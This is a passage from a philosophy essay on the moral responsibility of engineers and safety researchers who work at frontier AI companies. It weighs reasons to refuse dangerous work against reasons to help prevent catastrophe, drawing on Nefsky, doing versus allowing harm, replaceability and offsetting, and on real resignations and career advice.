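But C's reason has no obvious counterpart in cases of prevention. People probably have no reason to be among the causes of a good outcome that is certain to happen. Someone who insisted on joining a rescue that already had enough rescuers, just to be one of them, would seem vain. By making this separation, Nefsky therefore concedes that her symmetry doesn't account for everything that matters to these choices. It covers reasons to help, but people also seem to have reasons not to take part in harm that they can't prevent.

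An engineer who is certain that others will cause a catastrophe regardless can't refuse on the grounds that refusing would help prevent it, but may still have C's reason to refuse. A campaigner who is certain that governments will ban dangerous AI with or without another signature has no similar reason to sign.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Few people in AI are certain of the outcome, and while it is still open, the main argument for treating causing and preventing differently relies on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Pushing a child's head under water is doing harm, while watching the child drown is allowing it. Training a dangerous AI system counts as doing harm, and never taking up safety research counts as allowing it. The distinction could therefore explain why the engineer who trains the system is more blameworthy than a dentist who could have retrained as a safety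 researcher.

Consequentialists think doing harm is no worse in itself than allowing it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, James Rachels defended this view with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thinks Jones behaves just as badly as Smith, and that if killing is usually worse than letting die, other factors must explain why.

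Other cases suggest the opposite. In one of Frances Kamm's cases, you are driving five people to hospital for an antidote to snake venom. You will arrive too late to save them unless you drive over a healthy person blocking the road. It seems wrong to kill one person to save the five, although you may let one person die if that is the only way to save five others.

Warren Quinn explains the difference by appealing to people's rights over their own bodies. If others were allowed to kill you whenever they would gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community. Fiona Woollard adds that your body and belongings are yours only if other people may not impose harm on you and you are not morally required to give up whatever they happen to need. On this view, people can object if an engineer endangers their lives, but they can't demand that the dentist give up dentistry.

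An act can count as doing harm even if the same harm would have happened without it. Philosophers have tried to define doing harm as causing something that would not have happened in your absence. Frances Howard-Snyder replies with the case of Franz, an SS officer who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his friend Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The proposed definition implies that Franz merely allows the death, which is absurd. Howard-Snyder adds that Franz's act is no less wrong for the fact that Hans would have done it instead.

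Some conduct, such as removing a protection, is harder to classify as doing or allowing harm. On Jeff McMahan's account, the answer depends on who provided the protection, whether it needs continued support, and whether it is already working. On this account, a donor who stops paying for a safety team that depends on their support merely allows any harm that follows, while an intruder who switches off another company's working monitor does harm. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put removing protections in a separate category between doing and allowing harm. They think people should give up more to avoid removing a protection than to avoid merely allowing harm, and still more to avoid doing harm.

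### Harms with millions of authors

Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the "New Harms"*, argues that the line between not harming and helping has become less sharp. The traditional duties not to harm seem strict partly because they are easy to keep. Most people avoid killing or robbing anyone without much effort. But ordinary driving, shopping and eating now contribute to climate change and to the exploitation of distant workers. Lichtenberg calls these the New Harms, although she notes a precedent in the 1790s, when more than 300,000 people in England joined a boycott of slave-grown sugar. Avoiding such harms can take as much time and money as helping people does.

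She then asks which differences between the two kinds of duty remain. The clearest is that someone who has contributed to a harm has an extra reason to put it right. Anyone passing a pond should save a drowning child, but a person who pushed the child in has another reason to. The example doesn't show that this extra reason is large, because having caused the danger may not add much to an already very strong reason to save the child.

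On the other hand, a hundred dollars given to a good charity is probably more likely to help somebody than saving a hundred dollars' worth of fuel is to spare somebody harm. Lichtenberg adds that people can limit both kinds of duty to a fair share. She calls the comparison so far "something of a draw".

Her final comparison concerns cost. A bill of $10,000 may excuse someone from helping the homeless, but nobody thinks that James may kill his uncle because he will otherwise lose $10,000. Yet cost does matter to other harms. American courts have used a rule from Judge Learned Hand, under which a person is liable for an accident only if

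cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

For example, a $10,000 precaution against a 1 in 1,000 chance of $50 million in damage passes this test, because the expected damage is $50,000. Lichtenberg concludes that if cost limits one kind of duty, it should limit the other too.

She suggests that Hand's rule might be a useful model for the New Harms, but notes that each person contributes a fraction of the harm rather than a chance of causing it. For an engineer who makes no difference, the rule's result depends on which of these we use. If we use the engineer's chance of making a difference, the harm weighed against the burden of precaution is zero, and the rule requires no precaution. If we use a one-thousandth share of 8 billion deaths, the harm is 8 million deaths, which outweighs any salary.

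The distinction between not harming and preventing harm is also less clear for some people than for others. A customer who pays for a chatbot, like a driver buying petrol, is one of millions of people with little idea of what their money leads to. An engineer who trains the most capable models is closer to George. Lichtenberg guesses that at most a few thousand people could have done George's research, whereas hundreds of thousands or even millions share in the New Harms. Almost everyone can easily avoid training such models, since almost nobody has been offered the work. For most people, the duty not to build dangerous AI is therefore as undemanding as the duty not to rob banks. The burden falls on a small group who can usually find other work.

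### Duties on every occasion and duties over a life

A perfect duty applies on every occasion unless something weighty overrides it, while an imperfect duty leaves people some choice about when and how to fulfil it. If refusing dangerous work were a perfect duty and active prevention an imperfect one, people would have to refuse every time but help only now and then.

Nefsky distinguishes the cases differently. She holds that an imperfect obligation requires people to act, or refrain from acting, enough of the time. Ms. Green may therefore take an occasional drive to the woods, while Ms. Lavish is wrong to live as she does, even if none of her individual drives is wrong. Nefsky applies the same idea to giving aid, so a person who already gives a great deal may spend $30 at the cinema. A relief agency estimates total need and funds and then ships food in bulk, so $30 more or less will almost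 certainly change nothing.

Driving contributes to harm and giving to charity prevents it. Nefsky thinks that the duty to avoid driving and the duty to give both leave latitude, because one drive or one donation is very unlikely to make a difference. She says her discussion extends to activism. By her reasoning, someone who campaigns regularly for AI regulation may miss a protest, and someone who generally avoids supporting reckless AI companies may occasionally use one of their chatbots.

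It sounds much worse to say that an engineer is allowed to occasionally train a model that could kill everyone, but Nefsky doesn't have to accept this. She considers the possibility that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong every time, even though driving is not, and accepts that a good theory might need to treat the two differently. She also points out that a duty to do your fair share can be perfect if you get only one chance to do it, as with voting in a particular election. Deciding whether to work on a particular dangerous model may also be a one-time choice. And if a senior engineer has more than a tiny chance of affecting the outcome, the usual reason for allowing latitude doesn't apply.

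For an employee with a minor role, such as a technician who maintains the cooling in a data centre, the duty could be imperfect. Nefsky allows that a pattern of conduct can be wrong even if no act within it is, and twenty years of small contributions to dangerous AI might be such a pattern. But an imperfect duty never requires the technician to resign on any particular day, so it is easy to keep putting off. Nefsky notes that people who find it hard to eat less meat may do better to give it up altogether. A strict rule against dangerous work may be sensible for the same reason, especially as few employees can choose which weeks to contribute.

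People can't always choose when to actively prevent harm. Suppose you alone know of a fault in a system that its developer will release tomorrow. You couldn't justify keeping quiet by saying that you have already done your share of safety work this year. Critics similarly object that views limiting each person's duty to help might let someone walk past a drowning child. Nefsky answers that this objection has much less force if the limit applies only where one person's contribution is highly unlikely to make a difference.

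How much latitude people have therefore depends heavily on how likely a single act is to matter, whether it causes harm or prevents it. One remaining difference is that a duty to take part in prevention has to let people choose which efforts to join, because nobody can join every safety team, attend every protest and help to draft every rule. A duty to refuse can apply every time, since an engineer who turns down one dangerous project can still turn down all the others.

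People may also have a reason to help prevent a catastrophe without having a duty to do so. In the 3:16 AM interview *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard says that she has a moral reason to run a marathon for a charity that saves lives, but that nobody can demand that she justify not running it. Many people would say the same about a career in AI safety research. But a person who never did anything about a serious danger would be harder to excuse.

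### When doom looks nearly certain

Nefsky holds that the reason to help is stronger when the chance of the outcome is closer to 50 percent. If this applies to prevention, it should also apply to contributing to harm. An engineer who thinks there is a 99 percent chance of catastrophe would then have less reason to stop than a colleague who contributes just as much but puts the chance at 50 percent. Many people will reject this, because it seems that the more confident you are that your work is contributing to a catastrophe, the more reason you have to stop.

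The example with 1,001 people shows where the disagreement comes from, if we suppose the shared effort is harmful. When each of the others is slightly more likely than not to contribute, joining in has almost no chance of making the difference, but it almost certainly makes you one of the causes of the harm. The 50–50 factor then gives you less reason to abstain than when the odds were even, although people who mainly worry about having a part in the harm will feel they have more reason.

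Nefsky can explain their reaction by pointing to her other problem. The engineer's reason to help prevent the catastrophe weakens as the catastrophe becomes more certain, but the engineer may also have a reason not to be one of its causes. Wieland proposes that the reason to keep out of a harmful group grows as the harm becomes more certain, which fits this second reason much better than the first. Nefsky thinks his proposal is very problematic as a solution to the problem of collective impact but might be fine as an answer to a different question.

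If both kinds of reason exist, the engineer's total reason to leave need not weaken as doom becomes more likely. The researcher's reason to help does weaken when success is nearly certain, and nothing similar makes up for this, because there is little value in being among the causes of a success that didn't need you. Reasons not to harm and reasons to prevent are therefore most alike when the outcome is near 50–50, where the reasons to help are strongest, and least alike when it is almost settled. An engineer who uses a very high estimate of doom as a reason to stay is relying on Nefsky's account where it explains the least of what is wrong with staying.

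### Blame for harm and credit for help

If a thousand people contribute equally to a catastrophe, do they deserve as much blame as a thousand people would deserve credit for preventing one? Lichtenberg thinks that people who contribute less to a harm usually deserve less blame, so a shopper who buys sweatshop clothes is less to blame than George would be for his research. But a small share of an enormous harm can still be large. Dividing 8 billion deaths equally among a thousand people gives each 8 million, and the same division would credit each of a thousand successful safety workers with saving 8 million lives.

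On Gunnemyr's account, you can be to blame for a bad outcome even if you made no difference to it. Roughly, you are to blame if and only if your poor quality of will, such as caring too little, was one of the outcome's causes in the normal way. For example, if you and many others ruin a lawn by walking across it, you are to blame if your disregard for the lawn was part of the cause. An engineer could be to blame for a catastrophe on the same grounds, even if it would have happened without them.

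Gunnemyr's view also applies to people who fail to help. In his example, many supporters of the better party don't bother to vote, and the worst party wins by a comfortable margin. Each says that their vote would have changed nothing, given that the others stayed at home. Gunnemyr replies that these excuses are inconsistent with one another, because each person admits that they could have acted differently but treats everyone else's choice as fixed. And if we accept all the excuses, it is hard to explain how the worst party could have won because these people stayed at home.

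The same formula could be reversed to cover credit, so that you would deserve credit for a good outcome if your concern for it was one of its causes. A tester who helped prevent a catastrophe would deserve credit if they worked hard because they wanted to prevent it, but not if they cared only about the salary. Luck would affect credit and blame equally. A careless engineer may escape blame because no catastrophe happened, and a devoted researcher may miss out on credit because one did, although neither controlled the result.

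In practice, people blame those who contribute to a catastrophe more readily than those who fail to help prevent it, and they praise those who help prevent it more readily than those who merely refrain from contributing. Someone who has never trained a dangerous model gets no praise for it. Refusing to train one earns credit mainly when it requires a sacrifice, as when an engineer gives up a large salary. Joining a safety effort often earns praise, while not joining seldom earns blame.

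Even if the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to prevent harm, Quinn argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that blame depends much more on a person's motive and the harm they could expect than on how strict the right is. The police need less justification than your neighbours to enter your home, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as one by a neighbour. Jones, who leaves his cousin to drown, may likewise be as much to blame as Smith, who drowns his. An official who ignores a warning about a dangerous model because of a grudge could deserve more blame than a junior engineer who sincerely but wrongly believed the model was safe.

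### What the two kinds of theory conclude

A consequentialist can accept that reasons not to harm and reasons to prevent harm are alike, and can go further than Nefsky does. If stopping dangerous work and joining a safety team would each lower the risk of catastrophe by one in a million, require the same sacrifice and have no other effects, there is equal reason to do either. If neither would change anything, there is no point in doing either, however bad the outcome. On this view, the last torturer does no harm by turning the dial, and George should take the job.

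Consequentialists can soften these conclusions by pointing to side effects. Taking the job might make George more callous or set a bad example. Williams doubts that such effects are usually large enough, and suspects that people cite them to reach a respectable answer. He adds that if taking the job is best, George's guilt about it is irrational by utilitarian standards, and a strict utilitarian should give it no weight. Consequentialists can better explain why the torturer's act seems so bad. People who will turn a dial when it does no harm are likely to turn it when it does, so it is useful for everyone to be horrified by the act. But this does not show that the last turn of the dial is wrong.

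A non-consequentialist can agree that reasons to help are symmetrical but hold that other reasons count too. On the usual version of this view, the engineer needs a much stronger justification for adding to the danger than the dentist needs for not working against it. The engineer may also have a reason not to contribute to a catastrophe, even one that nobody can prevent.

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raise a difficulty for this view. They argue that almost anything we do will harm somebody in the distant future, through consequences nobody can foresee. If doing harm is so much harder to justify than allowing it, we should apparently do as little as possible. Our acts will also lead to just as many unforeseeable benefits, but Mogensen and MacAskill argue that these don't solve the problem, because doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm (Woollard, Howard-Snyder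 and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*).

The strict rule could be limited to acts that, as far as anyone can tell beforehand, raise somebody's risk of harm. Going to the shops would then be permissible, and training a dangerous model usually would not. But the rule would not cover an engineer who really makes no difference either, because that engineer raises nobody's risk. A non-consequentialist who wants to condemn the engineer's work has to appeal to whatever is wrong with C's bullet, and philosophers don't yet agree on what that is.

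## People whose work adds to both the danger and the protection

Safety researchers at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, can both add to the danger of a catastrophe and protect against it. Their research may help prevent one, but it may also help the company sell its models, raise money and train more powerful ones sooner.

### Applying the test twice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones that people rated highly. As 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) explains, the technique has helped developers control their models, and many people regard it as alignment research. It also made models more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field and left less time to deal with the risks. (80,000 Hours is a non-profit that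 gives career advice. It last revised this guide substantially in August 2024.)

Suppose a researcher is about to spend a year on a similar technique, meant to make models follow instructions more reliably. Nefsky's test gives a result for each of two outcomes.

The first outcome is that no AI catastrophe happens before the end of 2040. As with other safety research, a catastrophe might happen partly because the work was not done, so doing it could help prevent one.

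Research on getting models to follow instructions could help cause a catastrophe as well as prevent one. Without it, models might keep ignoring instructions, and businesses may stop paying for them and investors may lose interest. The most dangerous systems might then arrive years later, after governments have agreed on a treaty, and the catastrophe might not happen.

These results are consistent because each requires only that events *could* go a certain way. Only one of the outcomes will happen, so the year of research can't end up helping to bring about both. But while either could still happen, the researcher has a reason to do the work and a reason not to.

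Some safety jobs count only as prevention. Protecting a model from thieves may reduce the danger without speeding up AI development, and 80,000 Hours thinks that some jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk may even slow development down. However, safety research can add to the danger even if product teams can't use any of it. Ellen (2024) argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers. The post is a short list of reasons with little evidence, but a respected safety team could plausibly make a company look more trustworthy than it is.

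### Two reasons and no way to compare them

Nefsky's three factors don't settle whether the reason for the work or the reason against it is stronger. The stakes are equal, because causing the catastrophe would be as bad as preventing it would be good. The chances of the two outcomes are also equally far from 50 percent, because they add up to 100 percent. A 20 percent chance of catastrophe, for example, means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one, and both are 30 points from 50. The answer therefore depends on how large a part the research would play in each outcome, and Nefsky doesn't explain how to measure that.

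Comparing the chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe with the chance of helping to cause it is a poor way to decide whether to do research that adds to both the danger and the protection. Suppose the research would be among the causes of whichever outcome happens. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent would then see a 90 percent chance of helping to prevent it and a 10 percent chance of helping to cause it. For a colleague who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent, the numbers are reversed. By this comparison, the optimist should do the research and the pessimist shouldn't, regardless of how the research affects the chance of catastrophe.

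Nye and colleagues' measure, the chance of making a difference, avoids this problem by combining the ways the research raises and lowers the risk into one net effect. But if a researcher knows that the result will be the same whether or not they do the research, that effect is zero. The researcher is then left with two reasons based on helping, one for doing the research and one against it, and Nefsky's account provides no way to decide which is stronger.

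Someone who thinks that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to prevent harm might conclude that the reason against the work is stronger. The researcher could reply that speeding up AI is a side effect they foresee but don't intend. This does little to distinguish the researcher from the engineer, who doesn't intend a catastrophe either. A more relevant difference is that the researcher's work also protects people, while the engineer's may not.

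### The case for leaving

Jacob Coxon faced a simpler choice, because he worked on making models more capable. At first the job seemed to him much like any other mathematical research, but by the time he left, he was frightened of what the next models would be able to do (不懂经, 2026). This account comes from *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese article about *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight former employees of the leading AI companies.

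Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought neither of his employers was acting responsibly. He said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as careful. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity in the company when he left. His complaint is mainly a reason not to take part in a harm, and it would apply even if Anthropic trained the same models without him.

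Leaving publicly can also be a form of active prevention. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's statement. The heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the surge he caused. But if new laws might fail partly because too few insiders warn the public, his warning could count as helping to prevent a catastrophe, whether or not it changed the outcome.

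Joe Benton's choice to leave Anthropic's safety team and join METR was closer to the researcher's. Benton says that safety researchers who stay because they fear less conscientious replacements also "risk participating in enormous harm themselves". They have to weigh the difference they make by staying against their wish not to be part of a harm.

Benton's case for METR is mostly about helping to prevent catastrophe. Benton doubts that politicians will slow AI development while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them, and thinks independent checks could change this. Benton doesn't claim that METR would fail without one more employee, and says that no single organisation can do the job alone.

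Working for METR might still add a little to the danger. In October, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and a company could use such a judgement to reassure regulators and carry on as before. METR's review was probably too critical to reassure many people, but even an independent evaluator can make the companies it evaluates look more respectable.

Bengio asks staff at AI companies to consider whether they want to be part of "an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink", which is a concern about taking part in harm. He also argues that they could do more good elsewhere. He thinks that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to release, and that groups outside the companies lack time and people.

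One of those groups is LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design, so he is recruiting as well as giving advice. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero's research could also pass the test for causing a catastrophe, because businesses would like AI that reliably follows safety instructions. But LawZero has less reason to race because it has no shareholders. Bengio accepts that people have real reasons to stay at a frontier company, above all its information and resources.

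Some critics go further and tell engineers never to work at a frontier company. They say the companies put far more effort into making AI powerful than into making it safe, and will use safety research for both purposes. They object to contributing to the danger, and they also don't expect one more researcher to improve the odds of avoiding catastrophe much.

These critics need to explain why one more person would add noticeably to the danger but hardly at all to the protection. Their best answer is that companies already know how to turn useful research into better products, but don't know how to align a system much smarter than people. Some of the companies' own staff agree about alignment. Nolan reports that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning and said that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to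 find one.

### The case for joining or staying

One reply to the critics relies only on the difference one person can make. If frontier companies have a 20 percent chance of building superintelligence safely, a person who raised it to 20.01 percent would have achieved something great. That is true, but an increase of 0.01 percentage points is 100 in a million, about twice the highest published estimate of one person's effect. Anyone who uses this argument needs to show that such a large effect is realistic.

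The gain would also have to outweigh any time lost. If a year's delay would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, the figure assumed earlier for Anthropic's training delay, then about nine hours of delay would cut it by 100 in a million. A researcher who raised the chance of success by the same amount, from 20 to 20.01 percent, but brought dangerous systems nine hours closer would achieve nothing overall. Nobody can measure either effect that precisely.

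In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in detail why someone very worried about AI might join a frontier company. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, before joining Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. He thinks AI has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will cause this or play an important role in it, and that everyone who works there "should face this fact directly".

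Carlsmith's main argument is that he might make a difference. He thinks he is especially well suited to this work and could do it better at Anthropic than elsewhere. One objection to the work itself is that most of the danger comes from models that disobey such a document, however well it is written. Carlsmith has some sympathy for this but thinks the wording could still matter. For example, a model might cause a disaster by following a badly worded instruction. There may also be many unclear cases between obeying and disobeying.

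Carlsmith tentatively believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, because he feels worse about the situation when he imagines it without the company. He adds in a footnote that this comparison should include what all of Anthropic's staff would do instead. If many of them would work for METR, governments or universities, a world without Anthropic might look a good deal better.

Carlsmith doesn't think his decision to join Anthropic depends on whether the company does good overall. He says that someone who joins a harmful institution should normally expect to strengthen it, but that their own work may push the other way. He knows people doing good safety work at institutions he thinks are much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic. This is a fair point about making a difference, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about being part of a harm. Carlsmith acknowledges that an act with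 good results could still be wrong, and he relies on a fairly strong intuition that it is right for some people to take these jobs.

A reader of the post objected that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against the companies, perhaps by lobbying for a treaty. Carlsmith does argue that companies can help with restraint from the inside, by sharing convincing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. But he says most of his doubts are about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and he chooses not to go into the details, so readers can't check the comparison his decision mostly depends on.

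The advice from 80,000 Hours is "it's complicated", but its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards AI powerful enough to transform the world. It thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies speed up this progress, and it guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces the risk overall. This reasoning is about the difference the work makes. 80,000 Hours also warns readers that they might contribute to a catastrophe, and calls that a strong reason for care in itself.

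80,000 Hours' newer advice to people already in these jobs is to use their influence soon, before they lose it. *What should you do next?* gives the example of OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and won some commitments. It also mentions people who left OpenAI, including Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project. So the advice could lead some people to stay and others to resign.

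On *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd discussed another argument for staying. Even a handful of worried people inside a company could make the easiest safety improvements and raise the alarm if things got out of hand. Each additional person adds less, so the argument favors joining a company that has few such people. Carlsmith admits that Anthropic may already employ too large a share of them.

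Todd also thinks that very few people could do this well. Most employees who disagree with a company's mission leave within a couple of years, and people gradually become more like their colleagues. 不懂经 reports that some former staff interviewed by *New York Magazine* said leaders listened carefully and promised changes but then did little. People who left for such reasons may not be typical, but their experience counts against joining mainly to change a company's culture, which 80,000 Hours also advises against.

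Todd suspects some people's motives, since it is convenient to conclude that a well-paid job at a famous company is the best way to help the world. He suggests having friends who will challenge your reasoning, and writing down in advance what would make you reconsider. The same suspicion applies to most arguments for joining, and Carlsmith tries to guard against this bias by arranging his finances so that he could comfortably leave. But a biased argument can still be correct, and giving up a fortune doesn't prove that Coxon's argument was correct.

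### If someone else would take the job

People excuse dangerous work and defend safety jobs by saying that someone else would take the job. But if an equally good applicant would replace you, this argument removes your credit for the safety work as well as your blame for the danger.

Suppose that your work in a job would speed up AI development, raising the risk of catastrophe by 4 in a million, and improve safety, lowering the risk by 6 in a million. The table compares this with what would happen if you turned the job down.

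| If you turn the job down | Raises the risk by | Lowers the risk by | Effect of your taking the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does it | 0 | 0 | Lowers the risk by 2 |
| Someone just like you does it | 4 | 6 | None |
| Someone equally skilled but less careful does it | 4 | 3 | Lowers the risk by 3 |
| Someone careful but less useful to the product teams does it | 1 | 4 | Raises the risk by 1 |

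An employee whose replacement would be just like them can't deny responsibility for the danger (4) while taking credit for the protection (6). To defend taking the job, they have to say how their replacement would be different, and the last row shows that the difference could count against them.

A commenter on Ellen's post concludes that it is probably good for people worried about AI to take jobs making it more capable. The commenter thinks that if they turn these jobs down, the next applicants would be less skilled and less concerned about safety, and that a company's shared beliefs depend on whom it hires. But the argument holds only if the company gains more from the new employee's caution than from their skill, which seems unlikely if they spend most of the week making models more powerful.

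80,000 Hours considers it a weak excuse to say that someone else would do the job anyway, even if the work is only slightly harmful. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so you would probably do the harmful work better than your replacement. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that frontier AI companies are short of talented people, so hiring you probably means more work gets done.

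*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* uses the same shortage as an argument for joining, because an extra researcher lets a company do more safety work. If so, the employee deserves credit for the extra protection, but can no longer excuse any extra danger by saying that the work would have happened anyway.

Being replaceable doesn't by itself make the researcher's work superfluous by Nefsky's test, so the researcher still has both a reason to do it and a reason not to. The researcher may also have a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on the outcome, as George the chemist seems to. 80,000 Hours says there is a strong common-sense case for not doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would certainly do it.

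People are also harder to replace when many refuse the work together. Ellen wants everyone worried about AI to stop joining these companies, and would rather the companies hired less talented people. A company could easily replace one member of an eighty-person safety team, but probably not sixty at once. Each resignation could then help slow the company down, even if no single one made a difference. Each could also help cause a catastrophe, if the company kept training models without the people who used to check them. So refusing the work can pass Nefsky's test for both outcomes too.

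Companies use the same argument about one another. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence now is that someone else might do it anyway, but he notes that this can easily become an excuse for people who just want to be part of the action. Bengio rejects the argument and complains that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally. At most one of these claims can be true, and perhaps none is. Each company also helps make the argument true, because its decision to go ahead gives the others a reason to do the same.

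Even so, Carlsmith doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own. Some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic can't count on them to follow its example. If he is right about them, Anthropic's withdrawal could slow the race but would not end it. The company would then have to weigh the time gained against the safety work lost, which is the researcher's problem on a larger scale.

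### Whether safety work can offset a contribution to the danger

Someone who has added to the danger might hope to make up for it by helping with prevention, much as travellers offset their emissions by paying to prevent emissions elsewhere. In *Climate Matters* (2012), John Broome argues that people who offset all their emissions do no harm by emitting, because they leave no more greenhouse gas in the air than if they had emitted nothing.

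In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022), Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity ask more generally whether combining an act that imposes an excessive risk with another that reduces the risk by the same amount makes the conduct as a whole permissible. They answer that it does only sometimes.

Whether protective work can make up for adding to a danger depends partly on who bears the risk. A driver who speeds through one village can't justify it by paying for a safer crossing in another, because the children in the first village are still in more danger. Carbon is different because it mixes throughout the atmosphere, so preventing a tonne in one country makes up for a tonne emitted in another. AI catastrophe is like carbon in that it threatens everyone, so safety work would protect the same people that the engineer endangers.

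The comparison with carbon offsets fails mainly because the amount of risk that safety work removes hasn't been measured reliably. A traveller can estimate a flight's emissions and pay to prevent the same number of tonnes. If the traveller suspects that half of the offsets are worthless, buying twice as many should be enough. But published estimates of one safety worker's effect differ by a factor of about 5,000. An engineer who adds 5 in a million to the risk might need anywhere from one year to several thousand years of safety work to make up for it.

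Safety work may also help only in some circumstances. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that current methods can align very powerful systems. If they can, a researcher's work lowers the risk by 10 in a million. If they can't, the work only speeds up development and raises the risk by 10 in a million. The effects cancel out on average, but the researcher will have either reduced or increased the danger. Unlike a good carbon offset, which leaves the amount of carbon unchanged, this research leaves only the average risk unchanged. Anyone who thinks this is good enough must be willing to gamble on other people's behalf.

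The protection may not last as long as the danger. A method for detecting hidden aims protects people only if companies use it, and it may stop working on more capable models. If the same research also helped a company release a powerful system six months earlier, that lost time cannot be recovered.

In carbon markets, paying to protect a forest doesn't offset any emissions if nobody was going to cut it down. Similarly, safety research doesn't offset a contribution to the danger if another researcher would have done it just as well. If an employee is replaceable in both kinds of work and uses this as an excuse, then by the same reasoning they have added no danger that needs offsetting, and their safety work couldn't offset it if they had.

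It also matters whether a person could do the good without the harm. An engineer who trains dangerous models and gives a tenth of their salary to a safety charity could change jobs and keep giving, though perhaps not as much. The donations don't justify the job unless the extra money it lets them give achieves a great deal. A safety researcher can't separate the good from the harm so easily if a single technique makes models both safer and easier to sell, but they might be able to do similar work somewhere that adds less to the danger.

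Frontier companies have the clearest advantage in studying models that nobody outside can use. On The Cognitive Revolution, the host Nathan Labenz said that the newest models can misbehave in ways that older ones don't, so alignment researchers may need access to them. He thought that researchers who study how models work on the inside could still learn a lot from models that anyone can download. If he is right, researchers of this second kind have much less reason to take a job at a frontier company, where their work might also help cause a catastrophe.
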